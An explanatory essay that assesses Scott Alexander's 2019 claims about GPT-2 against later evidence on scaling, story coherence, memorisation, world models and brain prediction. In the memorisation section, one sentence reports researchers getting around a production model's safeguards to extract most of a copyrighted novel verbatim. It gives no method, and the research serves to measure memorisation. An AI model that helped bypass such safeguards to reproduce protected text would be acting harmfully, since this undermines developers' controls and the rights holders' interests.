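# Scott Alexander's 2019 posts on GPT-2, judged by what later models did

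## What was GPT-2, and what did Alexander claim about it?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text and can write by repeatedly choosing one. The AI company OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The following week, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published two posts about it on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In the first, "Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?", he argued that GPT-2 works in the same way as a dreaming brain. In the second, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", he answered a machine learning researcher who thought the program only blended together text from the internet. Both posts concern how much of what people call understanding can develop from practice at guessing the next word. There is now much more evidence on this question than there was in 2019.

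### A program that guesses the next token

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a single exercise. The program receives a stretch of existing text and guesses what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the true continuation would have had a higher probability. The unit of guessing is the token, a word or part of a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; a common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper behind the announcement, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such guesses:

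p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given every token before it, but GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly 750 English words.

A predictor of this kind can also generate text. A person supplies a prompt, which is the text to continue. The program computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In one of Alexander's examples, a good predictor given "I have a little" assigns high probability to "sister" and "problem" and very little to most other words. If the program draws "sister", it next predicts what follows "I have a little sister". For its published samples, OpenAI limited the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens at each step. Some randomness is needed because a program that always picks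 the most likely token tends to repeat itself.

GPT-2 differed from its predecessor, GPT, mainly in size. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To find pages worth reading, OpenAI used only links posted on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users.

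GPT-2 learned to translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree without being taught to. The web is full of people doing these things in passing, as when a journalist quotes a French phrase and then gives the English, and a program that predicts such passages well has to pick up some of the skill. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 and found that it had picked up some ability but performed poorly. When translating from French, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired examples scored 33.5. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences chosen at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The French result is the most striking, since the researchers had tried to remove foreign pages from the training text and afterwards found only about 10 megabytes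 of French in it. They trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and scores generally rose with size. The largest version answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. OpenAI therefore expected further gains from more data and computing power, so it held the general idea that skills would improve with scale before Alexander did.

In February 2019, OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and phishing. It released a medium-sized version in May, when it also began sharing the largest with selected partners. In February, outsiders like Alexander had to judge the full model mostly by what OpenAI chose to show.

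OpenAI picked the samples by hand, which it admitted in a footnote, adding that it thought them "not too unrepresentative". In the original layout of OpenAI's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, a label above each sample gave the number of tries it took. Some were first tries, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned of worse results on technical or obscure subjects. It also published some 500 random samples. A commenter on the forum Tildes, in the thread *better language models and their implications*, found some of these clearly weaker than the chosen ones but still extremely impressive.

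### The Civil War essay and the battle with the orcs

Alexander built his first post on two of the selected samples. The prompt for one was a homework assignment to describe the reasons for the US Civil War. The resulting essay, which took five tries, moves from slavery to states' rights to the American idea of the republic, like the work of a pupil who has heard all the right words. It lists Gettysburg twice, once misspelled, and attributes John Adams's remark about a "moral and religious people" to Thomas Jefferson. One sentence contradicts itself by describing a popular view of the conflict as both entirely about the South and not about the South at all. OpenAI's original begins with a journalist's byline, which is odd for homework. Alexander's reprint leaves it out.

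Alexander judged this essay generously, writing that even if GPT-2 had started by learning only that texts about the Civil War often use the word "Confederate", the habit had "flowered into a rudimentary understanding of how the Civil War worked". He argued that a program cannot get good at predicting what people write without learning something about their subjects, so "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". The essay is weak evidence for that claim, because one would also expect a jumble of the right names and phrases from a program that had learned only which words tend to appear together. OpenAI listed "world modeling failures" among GPT-2's known faults, giving the example of fires that burn under water.

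The other sample, which GPT-2 wrote on its first try, continues a sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, an elf and a dwarf from *The Lord of the Rings*, advance on a band of orcs. The orcs respond with "claws, claws, and claws", and a battle follows. Aragorn vows never to forget the day, Gimli and Legolas vow the same at some length, and Gandalf calls it the last battle in Middle-earth. The scene then changes abruptly to Rivendell, where Frodo finds a note on his pillow about the Two Rings.

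Alexander wrote that "the big picture is beautiful." GPT-2 had inferred the setting from two names and added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which the prompt doesn't mention. The events follow a sensible order, in which the heroes attack, the orcs defend themselves, the two sides fight, and the survivors talk it over. The story also fits the genre, since Good defeats Evil and then makes speeches about it. But the details were "a mess". Characters appear suddenly and disappear for no reason. The news that this is the last battle in Middle-earth comes without preparation and has no consequences. The move to Rivendell is unrelated to the battle, and it is never clear whether there is one Ring or two.

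Alexander did not say how many tries each sample took or mention that OpenAI had selected the samples. These omissions matter little for the battle, because it was a first attempt on a favourable subject, but they matter more for the essay and for any impression of how GPT-2 usually wrote.

### Why the text reads like a dream

The faults in the battle scene interested Alexander most. "This isn't a fanfiction, this is a dream sequence," he wrote, and he believed the resemblance to dreams was not a coincidence.

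The argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sense data and correcting its errors. Someone trying to predict a chirping noise may form the concept "bird", which then helps to predict many other things, including whether the noise will stop if someone shoots an arrow at its source. Alexander granted that the brain does more than predict, but he thought prediction was a very general method that also covers language. For example, people fill in the end of "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before they notice that anything is missing.

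He went on to say that GPT-2 does the same with text. He distinguished it from a Markov chain, a much simpler program that guesses the next word from the last one or the last few. He said GPT-2 takes account of the whole essay, forms an idea of where the discussion is going, and only then guesses, "just like we do". As evidence he cited the technical paper's section on LAMBADA, a test made up of passages whose final word a person can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 got 63% right, with the help of a filter that excluded filler words; the previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%. This is fair evidence that GPT-2 used distant context, but weaker evidence that it had any idea where a text was going, because the test asks for only one word at the end of a passage somebody else wrote.

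He then observed that any network that can predict can also generate, and that people speak and write in the same way. This is the basis of his comparison with dreams. A waking brain constantly checks its predictions against the senses. According to the dream researchers Hobson, Hong and Friston, whom Alexander quotes, the brain's model of the world keeps generating predictions during sleep, but the corrections stop. Similarly, once GPT-2 has its prompt, nothing outside the text corrects its predictions. Alexander also guessed that a dream starts from the day's events much as GPT-2 starts from a prompt, though he noted that the dream researchers do not say so explicitly.

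How GPT-2 generates text supports part of this. In training it always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own output, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input for the next. Once "the Two Rings" had appeared in the Rivendell scene, it was reasonable to keep writing about two rings.

But Alexander recognized that a lack of correction does not explain dream logic. Nobody has ever met a high-school maths teacher who was also Aragorn, so a good predictor should not predict one, even without correction. He offered three explanations and said he did not fully understand two of them.

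Hobson, Hong and Friston argued that a good model of the world has to be accurate but should also be simple. During the day, the brain pursues accuracy and its model grows more complicated. Alexander reported that some studies suggest the connections between brain cells get 20% stronger between morning and night. Hobson, Hong and Friston proposed that the brain simplifies its model during sleep, when it runs the model without regard to accuracy. Alexander wrote that he did not understand this argument at all. The simplest possible model, "the world is a uniform gray void", fails only because it does not fit the data, so he could not see how a brain could usefully simplify its model while ignoring accuracy. He also could not see why simplifying should require running nonsense through the model.

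Machine learning researchers Alexander had talked to brought up the wake-sleep algorithm and Boltzmann machines. In these older neural network designs, learning requires one phase in which the network works on real data and another in which it produces its own, so on this view a dream is a step in a computation. He admitted that he did not entirely understand these designs either.

Neither account carries over well to GPT-2, whatever it may explain about sleepers. GPT-2's parameters stay fixed while it writes, so it doesn't get simpler, and OpenAI trained it only on existing text, with no dreaming phase.

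Alexander's remaining suggestion, offered almost as an apology for his ignorance of the others, was that "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like." Both a sleeping brain and GPT-2 predict worse than a waking person. Perhaps keeping track of characters, maintaining context and remembering that one thing is not also another are the hardest parts of prediction, and so fail first in a weak machine. He imagined the sleeping brain idling at a figurative 5% of capacity and put the best AI of 2019 at about that level. This explanation covers both dreams and GPT-2. It also implies that a stronger machine of the same kind should stop sounding like a dream, which anyone could check once such machines were built.

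Alexander ended the post with a few sentences from GPT-2's continuation of a text about itself, in which it describes a language system "with no explicit rules for producing text". Sarah Constantin read the passage more closely in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* and found a flaw. The second sentence begins with "That is", as if to restate the first, but the first is about doing without task-specific training data, not explicit rules.

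### The reply to the researcher

The second post began with an email from a machine learning researcher who had read the first one and still thought GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that turned the internet into "a slightly unappetizing slurry". Alexander wrote that he had resisted the urge to say the same of the researcher's mother, and that it would have been true. He accepted the description and applied it to everybody. Using a range of plagiarists, from one who copies word for word to one who keeps only the idea, he argued that GPT-2 and people both blend what they have taken in, but differ in how finely they blend it.

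His other main point was about what he called faculties, specific skills that demand some precision and that nobody had taught the program. His examples were counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym, and writing poetry. He also called reason a faculty, and wrote that AIs did not have it yet but "can learn." To show how far this might go, he imagined a predictor with near-infinite data and computing power that receives the prompt "P != NP", a famous unproved statement about the limits of computation, and continues it with a proof. He said he was "trying to play down humans" rather than talk GPT-2 up.

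In *Meaningful*, another Slate Star Codex post, Alexander returned to the objection that a program trained on text knows only how words relate to one another. The post is a parable in which two children argue about whether an AI understands water.

### Four claims to test

None of this amounts to a forecast in the usual sense. The first post contains no dates and no probabilities. It is also silent on risk, although OpenAI had just withheld the model out of fear of misuse. The thought experiment about the proof assumes resources that nobody will ever have, so no deadline could refute it. Even so, the two posts contain four claims that later models can bear out or embarrass:

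1. GPT-2's incoherence comes from weakness, and should therefore fade as models of the same kind become more powerful. Alexander put the first half forward with a "maybe"; the second half follows from it.
2. Modelling language means modelling the world, and people who speak and write are doing the same kind of thing as GPT-2. The two halves can come apart, since a program might have a good model of the world and still work quite differently from a brain.
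3. Faculties that arise untaught from predicting text can come to include reasoning.
4. A strong enough predictor of text could prove a theorem that no one has yet proved.

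## Did GPT-2's mistakes disappear in stronger models?

Alexander's guess that GPT-2 wrote like a dreamer because it predicted badly has held up well for short texts. In a single page about Legolas and Gimli, GPT-2 changed scenes suddenly and was inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. Stronger models rarely make such mistakes at that length, but they still sometimes contradict themselves in longer stories and produce absurd results for some simple requests. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from scaling, which means training a larger model on more data with more computing power while keeping its design broadly the same.

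### Why long texts drift

When a model continues its own text, it also builds on its earlier mistakes, as with the two Rings. GPT-2 could also take in only about the last 750 words. In a longer story, it no longer had access to the opening and could contradict it.

Small error rates add up over a long text. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of contradicting something earlier. The chance that a 20-sentence story contains no contradictions is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 90%. For a 200-sentence story, however, it falls to 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a story ten times as long at about the same odds.

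These figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Later sentences have more earlier text to contradict, so long stories should contain errors more often than the formula implies. One error also tends to cause others, which doesn't change the share of stories without errors but makes the rest much worse.

### Rhyme, metre and Alexander Pope

Alexander could not get rhyme or metre out of the small public version of GPT-2, and he concluded that a program that had never heard sound could not work out such rhythms from strings of letters. The first test came within weeks, when Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, retrained that model on 117 megabytes of old poetry, about three million lines, and described the work in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*. The retrained model wrote steady iambic pentameter and could rhyme for a few lines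 at a time. Alexander wrote in *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* on Slate Star Codex, "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data."

Training the model on far more verse, without adding parameters, fixed a failure that Alexander had taken for a fundamental limit.

The imitations of Alexander Pope, who wrote in strict rhymed couplets, went less well. Given some of Pope's lines to continue, the model wrote one good couplet, then lost the rhyme, the metre and finally the grammar. One attempt produced the word "wholubil" and another ended by repeating "as well" over and over. Scott Alexander saw the same decline in the version without poetry training and asked his readers to explain it. A commenter called IdleKing blamed compounding errors.

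That is probably right, but part of the trouble was how people sampled tokens from the model. Gwern later recommended nucleus sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens at each step, because it greatly reduced the repetition without any change to the model. Poetry was also a lenient test, since readers don't expect every line of a poem to make sense.

### Marcus's questions

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set GPT-2 a harder test in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient. He granted that GPT-2 wrote fluently and usually stayed on topic, then gave it the openings of sentences that any adult could finish. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Told that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter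 lives there, it wrote that Peter had not known Susan was a ghost. It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's own pilot benchmark.

Marcus argued that predicting a number after "the total number is" differs from working out what has happened on the table. He treated GPT-2 as a test of a view he traced to John Locke, that a mind needs hardly any built-in knowledge and can learn nearly everything from experience. GPT-2's knowledge was still "superficial and unreliable" despite vast amounts of data and computing power. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

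In June 2022 Alexander gave the same prompts to a later version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and reported the results in *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that replaced Slate Star Codex. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. It counted the trophies and the cookies correctly. One doubtful case was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which it continued with "Spanish". Alexander defended the answer, arguing that Americans whose first language is English rarely say that they speak it. He also tried a similar example alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones.

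He then took six prompts from a second list, drawn up by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2020 to show the failings of the original GPT-3. The later version of GPT-3 scored 4.5 out of six. It got half a mark for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, where it had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court but now added that this would not normally be appropriate.

Alexander graded all these answers himself, and he had picked only prompts that earlier models had failed. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 examples, nearly their whole set. They counted 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven; in 2022 it answered five. They pointed out that a test confined to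 old failures can detect improvement but not decline. The objection is sound. GPT-3 also draws its words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second try.

Davis and Marcus also had a stake in the test they were marking, and they marked it strictly. They failed one answer because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup. Even so, they found the new version much less prone to bizarre answers and strange tangents, and its mistakes were subtler. This matters more than the scores for the claim about dreams, because the text was losing its dreamlike quality faster than it was losing its wrong answers.

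### What Alexander and Marcus disagreed about

Marcus replied to the rerun in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that a model was now more likely to answer any given prompt correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the models had larger stores of word sequences to draw on but still no working model of the world. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained on his published examples. He then offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, assuming GPT-4 was the same design with more data.

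Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that one model's failures are weak evidence of how later models will do. By his rough figures, GPT-3 had a hundred billion parameters to GPT-2's one billion, and it reasoned noticeably better. Marcus agreed that each version improved on the last and could not name a kind of problem that every future version would fail. Alexander asked why, in that case, progress should stop short of human ability. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He doubted that anyone would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked some essential mental ability.

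Alexander did not claim to know that scaling would be enough. He gave a 66% chance that some language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning before 2030, and only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm shift. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had offered evidence against scaling and had never claimed proof. He put the chance that such a shift is needed at 90%, compared with the 60% implied by Alexander's figure. He also called his GPT-4 offer a "sucker bet", which suggests that he had not expected Alexander to take it.

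Both men were right about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A user of the forum LessWrong gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported in *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs* that it answered every one correctly. One commenter suspected that the published examples were in the training data, but another altered a couple of them and saw no drop in performance. Someone else in the thread asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word in a sentence, and it picked the wrong word, so Marcus would very probably have won his bet.

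### The bet about pictures

Alexander did make a bet with somebody else, a commenter called Vitor. In 2022 Alexander had been trying to get stained-glass designs from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It tended to include everything he asked for but put it together wrongly. If he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, it might draw a creature that was half woman and half raven. Alexander predicted that a few months of research would fix most such problems. Vitor replied that they came from the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. He thought language models had the same weakness and did well only on vague requests such as "fanciful stories without much internal logic or continuity".

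They bet $100 in June 2022. The test used five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick and one for a llama with a bell on its tail. The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced an image correct in every detail.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had managed three of the five prompts. He had replaced the people in the prompts with robots because Imagen did not draw people, and he accepted one robot as a farmer though only its hat suggested it was one. After readers protested, professional raters at the data company Surge judged the pictures and accepted only one of the five. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, gave DALL-E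 3 two out of five.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five images right on the first try, and Gwern, whom Alexander and Vitor had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won the bet. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admitted that the sceptical raters had probably been right about the earlier systems, which had produced some correct pictures by luck. Vitor conceded too, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

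The outcome supports Alexander's view that models would improve, but a problem he expected to be solved in a few months took most of three years. It is only indirect evidence about the kind of mistake GPT-2 made, because a picture generator has to draw a scene as well as interpret a sentence.

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but argued in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that success on five prompts that had been public for three years does not show a general ability to combine parts into wholes. The same model failed four times in a row to draw a line of characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander answered that the model also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. He had already reported that it failed on a harder prompt,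 for a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

Marcus's prediction seems to have held so far. *AI image (mis)labelling*, an August 2026 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discussed a badly labelled map made with OpenAI's tools and observed that AI systems still cannot label diagrams.

### Where stories go wrong now

Stories offer a closer comparison with the Legolas sample. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 prompts to ask a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another language model then searched the stories for contradictions, such as a patient whose name differs between his hospital file and his identity card. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers averaged 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one for every eleven stories. The older GPT-4o averaged 0.711 per 10,000 words, even though its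 stories were only about 1,200 words long.

The real rates are higher, because the checker missed many errors. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, it caught 55% of them. Two professional web novelists caught 17%, so an AI story may be inconsistent even if a reader notices nothing wrong.

The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, so newer models seem to make mistakes at a fairly steady rate and carry on writing competently after each one. Gwern's Pope imitations instead got worse line by line until nothing was left. Most of the newer models' mistakes concern facts and the order of events, which fits Alexander's suggestion that keeping track of things is among the hardest parts of prediction.

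In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a different judge and counted every contradiction it reported. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna made roughly 8 contradictions per 10,000 words when writing stories of about that length in one pass. That is about 70 times the rate Li and colleagues reported for GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, so the difference must come mostly from the method of counting.

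By the strict count, a contradiction now appears every 1,250 words on average, compared with about every 50,000 by the lenient count, after a rough allowance for what the checker missed. At 15 words per sentence, the strict count means an error rate of about 1.2% per sentence. By the earlier arithmetic, nearly four in five 20-sentence stories would then have no contradictions. The true proportion is probably higher, since a short story contains less to contradict.

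Beyond 10,000 words, how often a model contradicts itself depends heavily on the software around it. Wan and Chen had GPT-5.6 Luna write novels chapter by chapter. When its only record of earlier chapters was a running summary of the plot, it made 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories and 9.4 in stories of 100,000 words. Wan and Chen's own system keeps a structured list of each character's situation, past events and unresolved promises, and lets the model look up earlier chapters. With this system, the rate rose only from 6.8 to 7.2. *ConWriter* (2026) also treats length as a general risk, but notes that some models do better at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

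A story can be consistent and still be dull. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant developed with authors, lists writers' complaints about AI prose: repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. These faults are nearly the opposite of those in dreams. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three models with 28 graduate-trained writers at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. When the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI version in both cases. This is good evidence about style in short passages, but not about plot. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which reports a similar comparison,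 used excerpts of at most 450 words and stated that a model could not yet balance coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words by itself.

### How much of this was scaling?

The best evidence for scaling is the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and some of that evidence comes from Marcus. He described GPT-3 as "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger", but he also called it better. If both statements are true, a larger model and more data eliminated a good share of GPT-2's mistakes with few new ideas.

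After that, the causes of improvement are harder to separate. Alexander credited his 2022 results to a bigger model, but Marcus identified the version in use by then as InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's example answers and ratings. Some of the improvement may have come from that training. Later models can also take in far more text at once than GPT-2 could, which removes one cause of drift. Many have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed.

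Size alone does not explain the differences among recent models. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, made 0.537 contradictions per 10,000 words, while Ring-1T, with about a trillion, made 0.539, although Ring-1T uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token. The expert judges' preferences changed because of training on particular books, and the novels became more consistent because of better record-keeping, with no change to the model itself.

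None of these studies separates the contributions well enough to say what percentage of the improvement came from scaling. In a comment on Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not cure false statements and poor reasoning. The progress since GPT-3 cannot refute that claim, because developers never relied on more data alone. It also doesn't show that scaling had stopped helping, because developers kept making models larger while they changed the training.

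## Is predicting text the same kind of thing that people do?

Alexander held that modelling language means modelling the world, and that people speak and write by the same sort of process as GPT-2. Experiments on the internal workings of neural networks now support a weaker version of the first claim. Progress since GPT-2 leaves the second open, because a model can make fewer mistakes without becoming more like a person. The second claim also depends partly on how the brain learns, which neuroscientists have not settled.

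### The plagiarist's scale

Alexander placed GPT-2 and people on a single scale, which he illustrated with plagiarism. A careless plagiarist copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and a still more careful one rebuilds the sentence. The most careful understands the idea well enough to put it in any words, and nobody calls that plagiarism. Alexander wrote that GPT-2 had reduced many battle scenes to the concept of a battle scene and built a new one from that, and that people do the same but blend their material more finely. He included original work in this. In his account, minor fantasy writers blend Tolkien, Tolkien blended history, literature and human experience, and Einstein was a very good recogniser of patterns.

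*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this reply and objects that people mean different things by "pattern matcher". The objection is fair, because a program that stores phrases and a program that has extracted an idea both match patterns, and either might write an acceptable sentence about mitochondria. Alexander's scale is useful only if someone can tell where a given system falls on it.

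*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) measured this for GPT-2 with a set of tests called RAVEN. The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings of 1,000 web pages that were not in its training data and had it write 1,100 tokens after each. They then searched the training data, about 7.7 billion words, for runs of words from GPT-2's output. A run counted as new if it appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the same passage. They ran the same search on the pages' real continuations, which people had written.

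GPT-2 produced fewer new word pairs than the human writers did, but most of its runs of five or more words were new, and its runs of more than six words were new more often than theirs. About 64% of its sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence, compared with 61% for the human text. So GPT-2 was not usually pasting stored sentences together, though in several cases it copied a passage of more than 1,000 words verbatim. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such passages appeared many times in the training data.

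Random nonsense would score perfectly for novelty, but the top of Alexander's scale requires a grasp of the concept. McCoy and colleagues therefore read through the words that GPT-2 had coined. Of these, 96% were well formed, including "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". GPT-2 was worse at meaning. It described a tank with a capacity of 4 ml that held 10.4 ml, and a "no-knockout" version of something that existed so that "you can actually be knocked out". When it invented an acronym and spelled it out, the letters matched only 28% of the time, compared with 81% in the human text. Alexander had listed matching words to acronyms among the skills GPT-2 had picked up.

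These results put GPT-2 at several points on the scale. It sometimes copied like the laziest plagiarist, but it also restructured sentences as freely as a person does, and it often missed the idea.

Later models have become better both at reproducing text word for word and at restating its ideas. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had not memorised most of the books they tested but had memorised a few, including the first Harry Potter novel, almost completely. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered about 96% of the same novel nearly word for word. These models can also summarise the plot and discuss it in new words. Language models can evidently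 retain both the ideas and the wording of a book, whereas a person who understands a novel well can seldom recite a page of it without a deliberate effort to learn it by heart.

### Looking for a board inside a network

Output alone is poor evidence for or against a world model, and Marcus and Alexander drew opposite conclusions from much the same answers. Some researchers therefore look inside the network. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, whose whole "world" is a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

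Researchers trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million random games of Othello, written only as lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of cases. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02% on a test that included such games.

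Next, the researchers tried to read the board from the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at any point in a game. They trained a separate small program, called a probe, to guess from those numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares. When they gave it the activity of a network with random parameters, it was wrong about 26%.

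A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers changed the numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that could not arise in a real game. The network had built a model of the board and was using it to choose moves, although it was trained only to predict the next move.

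Othello is far simpler than the world people write about. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Belinda Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) tested models on a task slightly closer to that world. The task is like the shell game: a model reads a series of swaps and has to work out where each object ends up. The models learned one of two procedures. Some combined neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combined those, until one rearrangement covered the whole series. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible answers, and then combined swaps in the same way to choose among the rest. Either way, the models computed the answer from the swaps instead of recalling which words tend to appear together.

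In 2019, a commenter called AISec, who worked in the field, wrote under the first Slate Star Codex post that GPT-2's design had no running record of which characters were alive, in pain or winning the battle. AISec expected engineers to add a component for this within a couple of years. The networks in the Othello and shell-game experiments developed their own running records without an added component. AISec's idea has held up better for very long stories, as Wan and Chen reduce contradictions in novels by keeping a list of characters outside the model.

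Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, supply the strongest evidence against Alexander's wording. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions very well. Newton worked out a law of gravity from such paths. To test whether the network had too, they gave it some further training to output the force on each planet, then looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense and changed from one group of solar systems to another. In Othello, they found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

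The Othello results are compatible. A network tracks the board because the board determines which moves are legal, but it doesn't need to be accurate about differences that don't affect the next move. Alexander's claim that modelling language "necessarily" involves modelling the world is too strong. Training on prediction can produce a real model of the world, which the critics of 2019 generally doubted, but only as much of one as the predictions require. Predicting text about many subjects requires more than predicting the paths of planets, so the planetary example may understate what a large language model learns. It still shows that accurate prediction is not sufficient proof of a world model.

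### Does the brain guess the next word?

Alexander based his comparison with people on predictive processing, the theory behind his account of dreams. Researchers later compared people with GPT-2 directly, and the best-known comparison is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022).

Researchers had 50 people go through the transcript of a half-hour podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. On average people were right 28% of the time, whereas always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. The words that people predicted well tended to be the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79, and GPT-2's top guess matched the people's most common guess about half the time. The agreement is impressive, but these people had been asked to guess, so the study doesn't show that anyone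 predicts words while simply listening.

To test that, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains. The researchers represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and fitted a formula to predict brain activity from it. The formula predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the patient heard the word. They concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, is always predicting the next word, but said the two process words by different internal mechanisms.

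Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found a flaw in that inference. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one was quite likely "Sherlock". A formula given "Holmes" can therefore partly estimate the brain's activity a moment earlier, when the listener was hearing "Sherlock", even if the brain predicted nothing. To test this, they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything, and the formula still beat chance before each word began. In most of the data it also did better for easily guessed words, which researchers had taken as a second sign of prediction. The standard corrections did not remove the effect. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion about signals that precede a word.

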